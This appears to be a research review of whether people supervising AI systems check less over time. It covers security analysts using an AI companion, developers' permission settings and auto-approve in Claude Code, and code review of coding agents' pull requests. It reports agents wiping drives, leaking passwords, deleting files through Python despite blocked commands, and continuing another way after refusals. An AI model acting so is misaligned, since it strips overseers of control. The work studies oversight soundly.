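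They also argue that analysts become more comfortable trusting the Companion when they can shape its behaviour. When analysts wrote their own standing instructions for it, its drafts had a median similarity of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. But drafts scored 94.2% when the researchers revised the instructions to change only the report's layout. Similarity, like an approval rate, can rise for reasons that have little to do with trust, and analysts may have made fewer edits to these drafts because they liked the format.

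Ticket times don't show whether analysts were checking less, either. The two busiest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, including the Companion's running time. Before it arrived, one had estimated 10 to 20 minutes for a ticket and the other about 15. The third regular user took a median of 20.6 minutes, with no clear saving over the earlier estimates, although this analyst also reported saving time. A shorter time could mean fewer checks or less copying and pasting. One of these analysts said the Companion freed up time to go into more depth on a ticket. If that was typical, analysts may have been checking the important parts more carefully than before.

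It is even harder to tell whether analysts checked tickets less carefully over time, because the totals for added screenshots and requests for evidence combine all three months. The Companion also changed during those months, which would complicate any comparison between earlier and later tickets. Because it was an experimental system that analysts used at their own risk, the researchers expected some caution and wondered how trust might change if a SOC adopted it officially.

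### The verdicts that analysts changed

Analysts kept the Companion's judgements less often than its prose. They agreed with its verdict on 72 of the 108 tickets and deleted its recommended action on 34.

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

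Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, which suggests they weren't simply approving whatever it wrote. Banstola and colleagues think such changes make overtrust less of a worry. Many of the changes drew on local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of alert, about a service that makes a program on a user's own computer reachable from the internet. University students often use such services, though the same activity might look alarming at a bank.

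However, 34 of the 36 changes made the verdict less serious, and analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The Companion may well have been right each time, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. But if any of those 38 alerts was a real attack, an analyst approved the mistake. The corrections to other verdicts don't show whether analysts would catch such a mistake, only that they were good at dismissing what they took to be false alarms. That is a large part of the job, and they had practised it for months before the Companion arrived.

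On 26 tickets, analysts also removed the Companion's statements of uncertainty before filing the report. They often had good reason, as with the students' programs, but later readers of the report will see a firm conclusion and won't know that the original draft expressed uncertainty. A team that wanted to look for drift would also have to keep the original drafts.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

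Practitioners seem to have noticed the same asymmetry. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers and security chiefs. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. They said their concern was moving from false alarms, the traditional burden of work in a security operations centre, to attacks that people would miss as they delegated more and relied too much on the models.

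One SOC manager recalled a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. The false alarms were a nuisance, but the team could see them and work out the cause. Mistaking a real theft for a backup would be an error of omission, and the team would have no alert to investigate.

The interviews are limited evidence of drift. The researchers showed each participant a definition of over-reliance, along with four other risks, and asked them to rate it, which may have made it seem more important. Participants had already raised their own concerns, so the worry probably wasn't just a product of the questions. Still, their worry about missed attacks doesn't show how many were missed. Thurner and colleagues also point out that people may have overstated how thoroughly they check a model's output.

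Some of the organisations had handed over decisions. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated parts of incident response. The team used a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The security chiefs argued that with so many alerts they had no choice but to automate.

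Analysts disagreed about how far this should go. One thought automated responses were too risky. Another argued that acting late was worse than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is reasonable for unnecessary locks, but it doesn't apply when the model clears an account that an attacker is using, because no one will ask for that mistake to be corrected.

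These were deliberate decisions, so they don't count as delegation drift by themselves. Drift could come later, if people gradually stopped reviewing what the automation did. One engineer's SOC went through the early part of this sequence during the study. At the time of the interview, the team was testing a model that wrote the text of incident reports, and wasn't sure the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the model was in regular use. It's unclear from that update whether the quality had improved or the team had become less demanding.

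### What practitioners report on forums

In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 892 posts from three cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use for language models, 139 concerned triage and incident response. The uses people had actually adopted leaned more towards lower-risk tasks that a person could control and check more easily, so the 139 posts may overstate how much decision-making teams had handed over.

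Only five posts described systems that handled whole classes of routine alerts with little human involvement. In one, a self-described security chief wrote about software that rated each incident's severity and could then disconnect machines from the network or disable suspicious accounts. A post outside those five described a team that let a model assess noisy, low-impact alerts and passed only the unusual ones to people. Many teams were more cautious. A senior analyst reported that a model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two, but that the team didn't let it take any action.

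The five posts are some evidence that such handovers happen, but they can't be used to estimate what share of SOCs work this way. Several posts might come from one workplace, the researchers couldn't verify anyone's job, and people who discuss AI tools on Reddit are probably keener on new technology than their colleagues.

Another 18 posts praised language models for sorting alerts accurately or automating triage, including by removing false alarms before an analyst saw them. The same change worried the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed. An analyst can tell right away that her queue is shorter, but not whether one of the removed alerts was real.

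Nath and colleagues found that posters tended to be positive about what the tools could do and how much time they saved, but negative about their reliability and about letting them act alone. In ten posts, people complained that checking the output created extra work. The researchers didn't follow the same teams over time, so they couldn't see whether someone who complained about checking in 2024 was still checking the output in 2025.

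Growing routine use is well documented at eSentire and at the university, where researchers kept logs. So far, a gradual handover of decisions is mostly something practitioners fear or report. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same analysts on comparable alerts for months and record what they opened before each decision. They would also need some alerts with known answers, as in a phishing-triage trial, to tell whether an analyst who opens fewer logs has learned which ones she can safely skip.

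## How do the permissions given to coding agents change with experience?

Programmers' tools keep a kind of record that the SOC studies lacked. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and testing the results. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through it in steps, reading the result of each before choosing the next. It may take hundreds of steps, and it usually has the same access to the computer as the developer. Many steps use the shell, a text interface that can start almost any program, so a mistaken command can delete files or publish them.

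Most agents therefore stop before some actions and show a permission prompt, which asks the developer for approval. For example, before Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs a project's tests, it shows a prompt that includes the options "Yes", "No" and "Yes, and don't ask again". The last option creates a standing permission, an approval that stays in force for later actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers any command that starts the same way. Developers can also turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. Claude Code's most permissive version of this setting is its "bypass permissions" mode.

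These choices last for very different lengths of time, according to Anthropic's documentation:

| The developer's choice | What the agent may then do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Run this command | Once |
| Don't ask again, for a shell command | Run any command that matches the pattern | Permanently, in that project's folder |
| Don't ask again, for file edits | Edit files | Until the session ends |
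| Bypass permissions | Nearly anything the developer hasn't explicitly forbidden | While the mode is on |

Each permission choice is logged, so researchers can see developers gradually give the agent more authority. The logs are much less informative about attention, since a click on "Yes" looks the same whether or not the developer read the command. Developers deliberately turn on auto-approve, but they can still drift into over-reliance if they turn it on for small tasks and leave it on as the tasks get bigger.

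### From the first sessions to the 750th

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by the number of sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that users steadily come to trust the tool more. It adds that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some users may be changing a setting that never suited them.

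Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of very long turns. Because the rise was smooth across new model releases, Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation. Heavy users may have been becoming more trusting or attempting bigger tasks.

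After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter. One possible reason is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. People returning from the holidays may also have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, says the longest turns lengthened again when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. If so, model quality matters more than the smooth autumn curve suggests. Because the length of the longest turns can change when new users arrive, it is a poor measure of how any one person's trust develops.

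### Do more interruptions mean closer monitoring?

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to step in later. Experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as a form of active monitoring. If so, auto-approve grows mostly because experience gives users good reason to trust the agent.

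Some of Anthropic's other data supports this. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate how well users understood the task in about 400,000 sessions. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, for instance through passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So the people who delegated more per prompt also got better results. But the ratings measured expertise at the task, not how long someone had used the tool. Claude also rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, and a session that goes smoothly may make the user look more expert.

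The tenure figures have a more basic problem, because they compare users at different stages and the people at each stage may differ. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always use auto-approve while 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit, the auto-approvers are 20 of the remaining 50 users. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, although no one has changed how they use auto-approve. Something similar may have happened at eSentire, where a few analysts stopped using the AI after a bad answer or a refusal.

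The most experienced group is also made up of unusually heavy users. Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026, and it covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day, weekends included. Following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from people changing their habits.

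Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns contain a mistake.

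Interruptions per turn can also rise while supervision per action falls. Suppose new users average five actions per turn and experienced users average 12, as novices and experts do. New users who interrupt 5% of turns would then interrupt once per 100 actions, while experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns would interrupt 0.75 times. The real figures may differ, but the per-turn rate can nearly double without anyone watching more closely.

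The two averages may also describe different people, with some experienced users interrupting often and others turning on auto-approve. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because developers can test it before release. The shift might be slower in law or medicine.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as a good sign too. Both trends may well be healthy, but it is hard to say what pattern would count as a warning if more interruptions are read as active monitoring and fewer interventions as well-placed trust. The success rate is more useful evidence because it at least bears on whether the delegation worked.

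People also seem to supervise agents less on complex work. Among agents that other companies build with Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but a reviewer would also expect mistakes to be hardest to spot in complex work.

### How delegation grew among Anthropic's staff

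In an earlier, more detailed study of the same staff, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Between February and August, the longest chain of actions without human input in each transcript grew from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

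The mix of work also changed, as building new features rose from 14% to 37% of transcripts and designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%. Engineers said they usually kept design for themselves, but many said that what they held back continued to change as the models improved.

One engineer compared the progression to using Google Maps, first for unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. The engineer now follows the app even when it suggests a different route, trusting that it has compared the alternatives. Delegation can similarly spread from tasks a person can't do to tasks she could easily check. She might then stop checking, just as few commuters drive the other route to compare.

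Most staff still described themselves as careful, preferring to delegate work that they could easily verify or that mattered little if it went wrong. More than half of respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest answer available, so it includes people who could delegate nothing as well as those who could delegate a fifth. Respondents' ideas of full delegation also varied, from no verification to light oversight.

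The survey answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company whose product they were rating and had to remember their habits from a year before. The transcripts are stronger evidence that the agent did more between human messages. But the models also improved between February and August, so longer chains of actions could reflect better software, more trusting engineers or both.

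### What a 97% approval rate means

By August 2026, Anthropic was less optimistic about individual approvals. Its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argues that many must be clicking by reflex. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the post promotes a mode in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts.

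If only one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, though, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99.9% of them. Whether the rejected 3% includes the dangerous commands matters more than the approval rate. Anthropic tested this separately by showing each of 1,053 paid testers a planted dangerous command.

Rejections have fallen from seven in 100 prompts to three since an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. Standing permissions should have raised the rejection rate. When developers tell the agent to stop asking about commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should be more doubtful, and a careful reader would reject more of them. Perhaps the agent now proposes fewer bad commands, people read the prompts less, or new users approve more readily. Anthropic doesn't explain how it sampled either figure, so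 the comparison is only rough.

### How one click becomes lasting authority

Standing permissions are the clearest case in these logs of an agent's authority growing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written by hand at least one shell allow-rule, a pattern that lets every matching command run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that goes through an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one.

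A rule that allows Python is broad because it matches only the start of a command, regardless of what the command does. Suppose a developer gets tired of approving a small Python script that checks her code, and allows all Python commands. The agent can now run a Python program that deletes a folder, reads her passwords or uploads a client's data, and she won't see a prompt. If the agent runs 40 Python commands a day, her one decision will cover nearly 9,000 commands over a working year.

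Blocking obviously dangerous commands isn't enough to prevent the damage they can do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a developer can forbid the shell's standard delete command, and the agent can still delete the same file through Python. Approving even a single command can also allow more than it seems to. A prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands.

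People may not write narrower rules because such rules don't always stop the requests for approval. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes listing more than 80 permitted patterns for Claude Code, including ones for unpacking archives and looking up internet addresses. The prompts kept coming because Claude Code often joins several commands into one line, and the developer found that it asked about the combined line even when a rule covered every part. A week of trying other ways to write the rules didn't help. This is one person's experience with one version of the product, but it shows how a cautious user can end up choosing between constant prompts and a rule that covers almost everything.

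Standing permissions are easier to grant than to remove. The agent regularly asks the developer for permissions it lacks, but no similar prompt asks her to take any back. Once she has allowed a type of command, she no longer sees the prompts that might have made her reconsider, and she has to remember the rule and open her settings to remove it. Even Anthropic's automated review suspends the broadest rules only while it is on. They stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

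The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace it would reach everyone within a year, so growth will have to slow. Part of the growth may come from old rules, since someone who wrote one in March and forgot about it still counts in June. The share can therefore rise even if people write rules no faster than before. The same is true of the 62% who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are better evidence of current habits.

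An audit that flags only unauthorised actions would miss growth in what a coding agent is allowed to do. To catch it, an auditor would have to check when the developer last reviewed each permission rule and what the rule has allowed since.

### What developers say about their own checking

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked developers how they handle permissions. They interviewed 18 coding agent users between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

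Of the 107 respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The same proportion said they skimmed requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This sounds like habituation, though it could also be a reasonable response to many harmless requests.

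Almost a third of respondents (31.8%) also said they watched the agent less after it had worked reliably several times. Still, about 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. This pattern roughly follows the cost-benefit rule for checking.

One developer described having three hours to deliver something, so they tested whether the code worked without reading any of it. That decision reflected time pressure more than the agent's reliability. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. An agent that learned from past clicks would turn approvals given by a tired or rushed developer into standing permissions.

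Even users who refuse requests can lose track of what an agent is doing. One interviewee rejected several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Two others gave an agent broad access for a narrow task and found that it had changed other projects or created extra files, all within the permissions they had granted.

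These are self-reports that no one compared with the volunteers' logs, and Salerno and colleagues think the proportion who became less careful is probably an underestimate. The volunteers came partly from professional contacts and Reddit, so they may have stronger views about permissions than most developers.

### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated impact. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten working code and leaked passwords. Among the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

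Human review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on auto-approve, which developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the user had seen a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. Paying more attention isn't enough in such cases, because reading a prompt closely doesn't help if the danger is inside a script that the prompt only names.

The reports aren't enough to determine how much auto-approve adds to the risk. It appears in 28% of them, but 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so the share might be similar even if the setting made no difference. This comparison is crude because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a session where nothing went wrong, and the reports rarely make it possible to trace how the user's habits had changed over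 the preceding months.

In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and did not turn it back on afterwards. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

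## Do reviewers check less as they approve more?

Code review leaves a fuller record than permission prompts do, because reviewers often write comments as well as giving a verdict. In open-source projects this record is public, so researchers can follow the same people for months and see whether they comment less as they approve more. In the main study of this kind, they did, but the study doesn't show whether they had stopped paying attention or the code had improved.

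### How code review works

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. It shows which lines the author wants to add or remove, so that other people can examine them before anyone merges the change into the project. On GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, a reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes, or comment without giving a verdict. She can also attach inline comments to particular lines. For example, she might write "this fails if the list is empty" beside a line, wait for a correction, and then approve the request.

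Coding agents now open pull requests, and a person may review them as she would a colleague's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. A reviewer who approves code without reading it misses that knowledge, even when the code is good.

### The same 400 reviewers, early and late

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. Their data came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests to fairly popular GitHub projects, and included 11,429 reviews by these people from January to July 2025.

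The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. The researchers also divided the reviews into ten groups by experience, from people's first reviews to their latest, which shows a larger change:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
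| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments fell by 22%, and the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late halves.

These approval rates are shares of reviews, so they don't show what share of pull requests people eventually accepted. Suppose a reviewer comments on a pull request in two reviews and approves it in the third. Her approval rate is 33%. If the next pull request needs only one review with comments before she approves it, her rate for that one is 50%, although she accepted both. Part of the rise could therefore come from agents needing fewer attempts. Still, reviewers who gave a verdict also became more favourable, with approvals rising from 71% of verdicts in the earliest tenth to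 88% in the latest.

Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change. Chance alone would have moved about as many people down as up, so the overall shift is probably real. But it's hard to tell whether any one reviewer changed. The median reviewer had 17 reviews, or eight or nine in each half, so a single different verdict would change the approval rate for that half by around 12 percentage points.

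### Was it the reviewers or the calendar?

Approvals could have risen for reasons unrelated to a reviewer's experience, such as everyone becoming more lenient during 2025 or agents starting to submit easier changes. Yu and colleagues checked several of these possibilities.

They first tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the number of past reviews and the calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. The researchers conclude that experience drove the trend. However, the two effects are hard to separate because a person's experience and the date always increase together. The model can separate them only when someone reviews at an uneven pace, for instance ten pull requests in one week and none in the next month. Most people also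 had few reviews to analyze.

The size of the changes doesn't explain the trend either. The median number of lines in a pull request stayed about the same, so agents weren't submitting smaller changes that were easier to approve. But size is only a rough guide to a change's difficulty, and almost no guide to its quality.

The most useful check is a comparison with 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests, which Yu and colleagues collected from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code, which reached 41.7% in July. If reviewers had become more lenient about all code, the approval rate for human code should have risen too.

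This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, but it isn't evidence against the agents having improved. If the agents improved and human programmers didn't, reviewers who read every line would produce much the same two trends. The comparison also pools all reviewers each month instead of following individuals. Only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human code also reviewed agents' code, and too few had enough reviews of both kinds for the researchers to compare how each person treated the two.

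Yu and colleagues also checked indirectly whether improvements in the agents explained the rise in approvals, using people who had reviewed code from two or more agents. If a single agent had improved, these reviewers' approvals should have risen mainly for that agent, but they rose by about nine or ten points each for Copilot, Codex and Devin. The researchers interpret this as a change in the reviewers, though they warn that the sample is small. All the main agents also received updates during 2025, so reviewers could have been responding to several improvements at once.

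### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the pattern. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code is usually sound, which would be earned trust. They may have had more to review than they could manage. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many uneventful reviews. These explanations make partly different predictions:

| | Inline comments | Time until review | Approval of human code |
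|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Fewer, if the code has fewer problems or needs less checking | Little change, or shorter | Little change |
| Workload | Fewer, because each review gets less time | Longer, because requests wait in a queue | Also rises |
| Habituation | Fewer, even if the code has as many problems | Little change, or shorter | Little change, if the habit is specific to agents |
| What happened | 22% fewer | 3.5 times as long | Didn't rise |

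None of the three explanations accounts for all the findings by itself. Earned trust and habituation don't explain the longer wait, and workload doesn't explain why reviewers didn't become more lenient with code written by people, unless they saved their remaining time for reviewing colleagues' work.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation. On their account, pull requests spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading each one. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. They also point to a strong link between rising approval and less inspection. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. They suggest that teams rotate their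 reviewers.

The first part of this argument seems too strict, because well-founded trust is also a reason to check less. Yu and colleagues partly concede this when they say that some of the reduction may be rational. The waiting time doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it runs from the opening of the pull request to the review and so includes nights, meetings and other work. A reviewer might leave an agent's requests until last because they trust the agent and the requests seem safe, or because they approve by reflex and the requests seem dull.

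The link between approvals and comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an approval probably needs fewer comments than a request for changes. Suppose reviewers write 0.3 comments on average when they approve and 1.3 when they don't. If approvals rise from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, the overall average falls from 1.02 comments to 0.88, even if reviewers handle each kind of review as they did before. With these invented figures, the change in verdicts alone would produce about two-thirds of the observed fall.

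If habituation was responsible, scrutiny should have partly recovered when people returned after several weeks away. The reviews are dated, so Yu and colleagues could have tested this, but they didn't.

### Why fewer comments may not mean less attention

The study's largest gap is that it didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. Suppose a reviewer finds every problem and writes one comment about each. If the average pull request goes from 1.01 problems to 0.79, her comments will fall by 22% and her approvals will rise, even though she checks just as carefully. A reviewer who has begun to miss a fifth of the problems would leave a similar record. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as the explanation.

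Comments also serve purposes other than criticism. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that about 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in the same dataset were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error. Such instructions could become rarer because the agent needs less steering. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests, but note that the people in charge may have inspected some of them without recording it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up to the habituation study, found that the comments people did write didn't become shorter or less specific with experience.

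A longer record of AI software projects suggests that review comments are becoming less frequent on human code too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted people's inline comments per thousand lines of code under review. By June 2026, pull requests with signs of AI use received comments at 36% of the early 2024 rate for all pull requests, and those without such signs at 46%. The drop in both groups points more to overloaded reviewers than to a habit formed by reviewing agents' code. However, some of the second group surely contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. Regular contributors were also submitting far more code, and if a pull request doubles in length but gets the same number of comments, its rate per line halves.

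Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction in a different collection of public projects. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had received no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human code. They present this as a conflict with the habituation study, but both results could be true. A project might start requiring a person to look at every pull request from an agent while its reviewers spend less time on each one.

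Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work.

### A company that doubled its output

Public projects depend partly on volunteers, who can ignore pull requests if they are busy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized software company where reviewers couldn't ignore them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

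The company roughly reached its goal. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. It also had more developers, so the total volume of pull requests had tripled. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Some of this shift was deliberate rather than delegation drift, since the company began to send certain changes through AI review and automatic approval.

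The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the change, but the number of reviews she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and to have approved much of the rest without it. That fits the workload explanation well and doesn't require anyone to have lost interest. The slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments also took longer. Before the change, they took at least 63 hours to get from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion. That minimum rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

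When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than the others and were just as likely to receive a human review. This suggests that reviewers had not become especially trusting of AI code, since they should then have commented on it less. By the end of the study, though, so much of the code was AI-authored that the little that wasn't may have been unusual, and the label might partly reflect how complex a change was.

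The company's data show that approvals without comment can multiply while each person does as much careful reviewing as before. A manager who looked only at the falling percentages might conclude that reviewers had become careless, when the percentages fell because their workload had doubled. The company differs from the public projects in many ways, so its data can't establish why the reviewers in the habituation study behaved as they did.

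### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden increase in bad code getting through review. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly.

The merge rate isn't much help because, like an approval rate, it partly depends on how strict the reviewers are. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran automated quality checks on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found that merging was not a reliable sign of quality.

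Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the reviewer has made her decision. A flat revert rate makes it unlikely that reviewers were approving many changes that immediately broke the product. But developers can revert only the mistakes they notice. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them have serious defects, and people notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 1%. If the number of defects doubles to 40 but people now notice only a quarter, the rate is still 1%. The rate could even rise because people are paying closer attention and noticing more of the defects.

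The total can also grow with output while the percentage stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had increased reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4 and pull requests overall by a factor of 1.8. There were therefore more reverts, even though they made up a smaller share of pull requests.

Developers can also leave a faulty change in place and repair it with another pull request, which doesn't count as a revert. At the company, AI use increased bug fixes per developer 2.6 times. Some of these may have repaired AI-written code, while others may have cleared old bugs that nobody had previously had time for. The researchers found that in the week after an AI-authored change, the developer was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature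 there. This suggests that developers were busier in general, although the data didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-authored change.

In studies of public projects, how well agents' code holds up compared with people's depends on the measure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked reverts for 90 days and found that projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for three other agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked instead for follow-up repairs and found them within 30 days for 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests, 1.62 times the rate for people's.

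The flat revert rate at the company still shows that the serious, visible failures that lead to reverts didn't become a larger share of the work, even though human reviewers commented on a much smaller share of the code. The code may have improved, the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the missing comments may rarely have prevented such failures. Slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change safely, might not lead to a revert for years.

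## Do people miss more errors the longer they work with an assistant?

In a few experiments, people caught fewer errors as a session went on. Experimenters set tasks with known answers, or plant an error and record who catches it, because a review log can't show what the reviewer missed when nobody knows how many errors there were. The decline over a session explains fewer of the misses than one might expect, and nearly all of these experiments cover a single sitting.

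The early evidence came from research on cockpit automation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while they did other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than people with the variable one. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So time alone didn't make them careless, which fits the theory that complacency depends on competing tasks.

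*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

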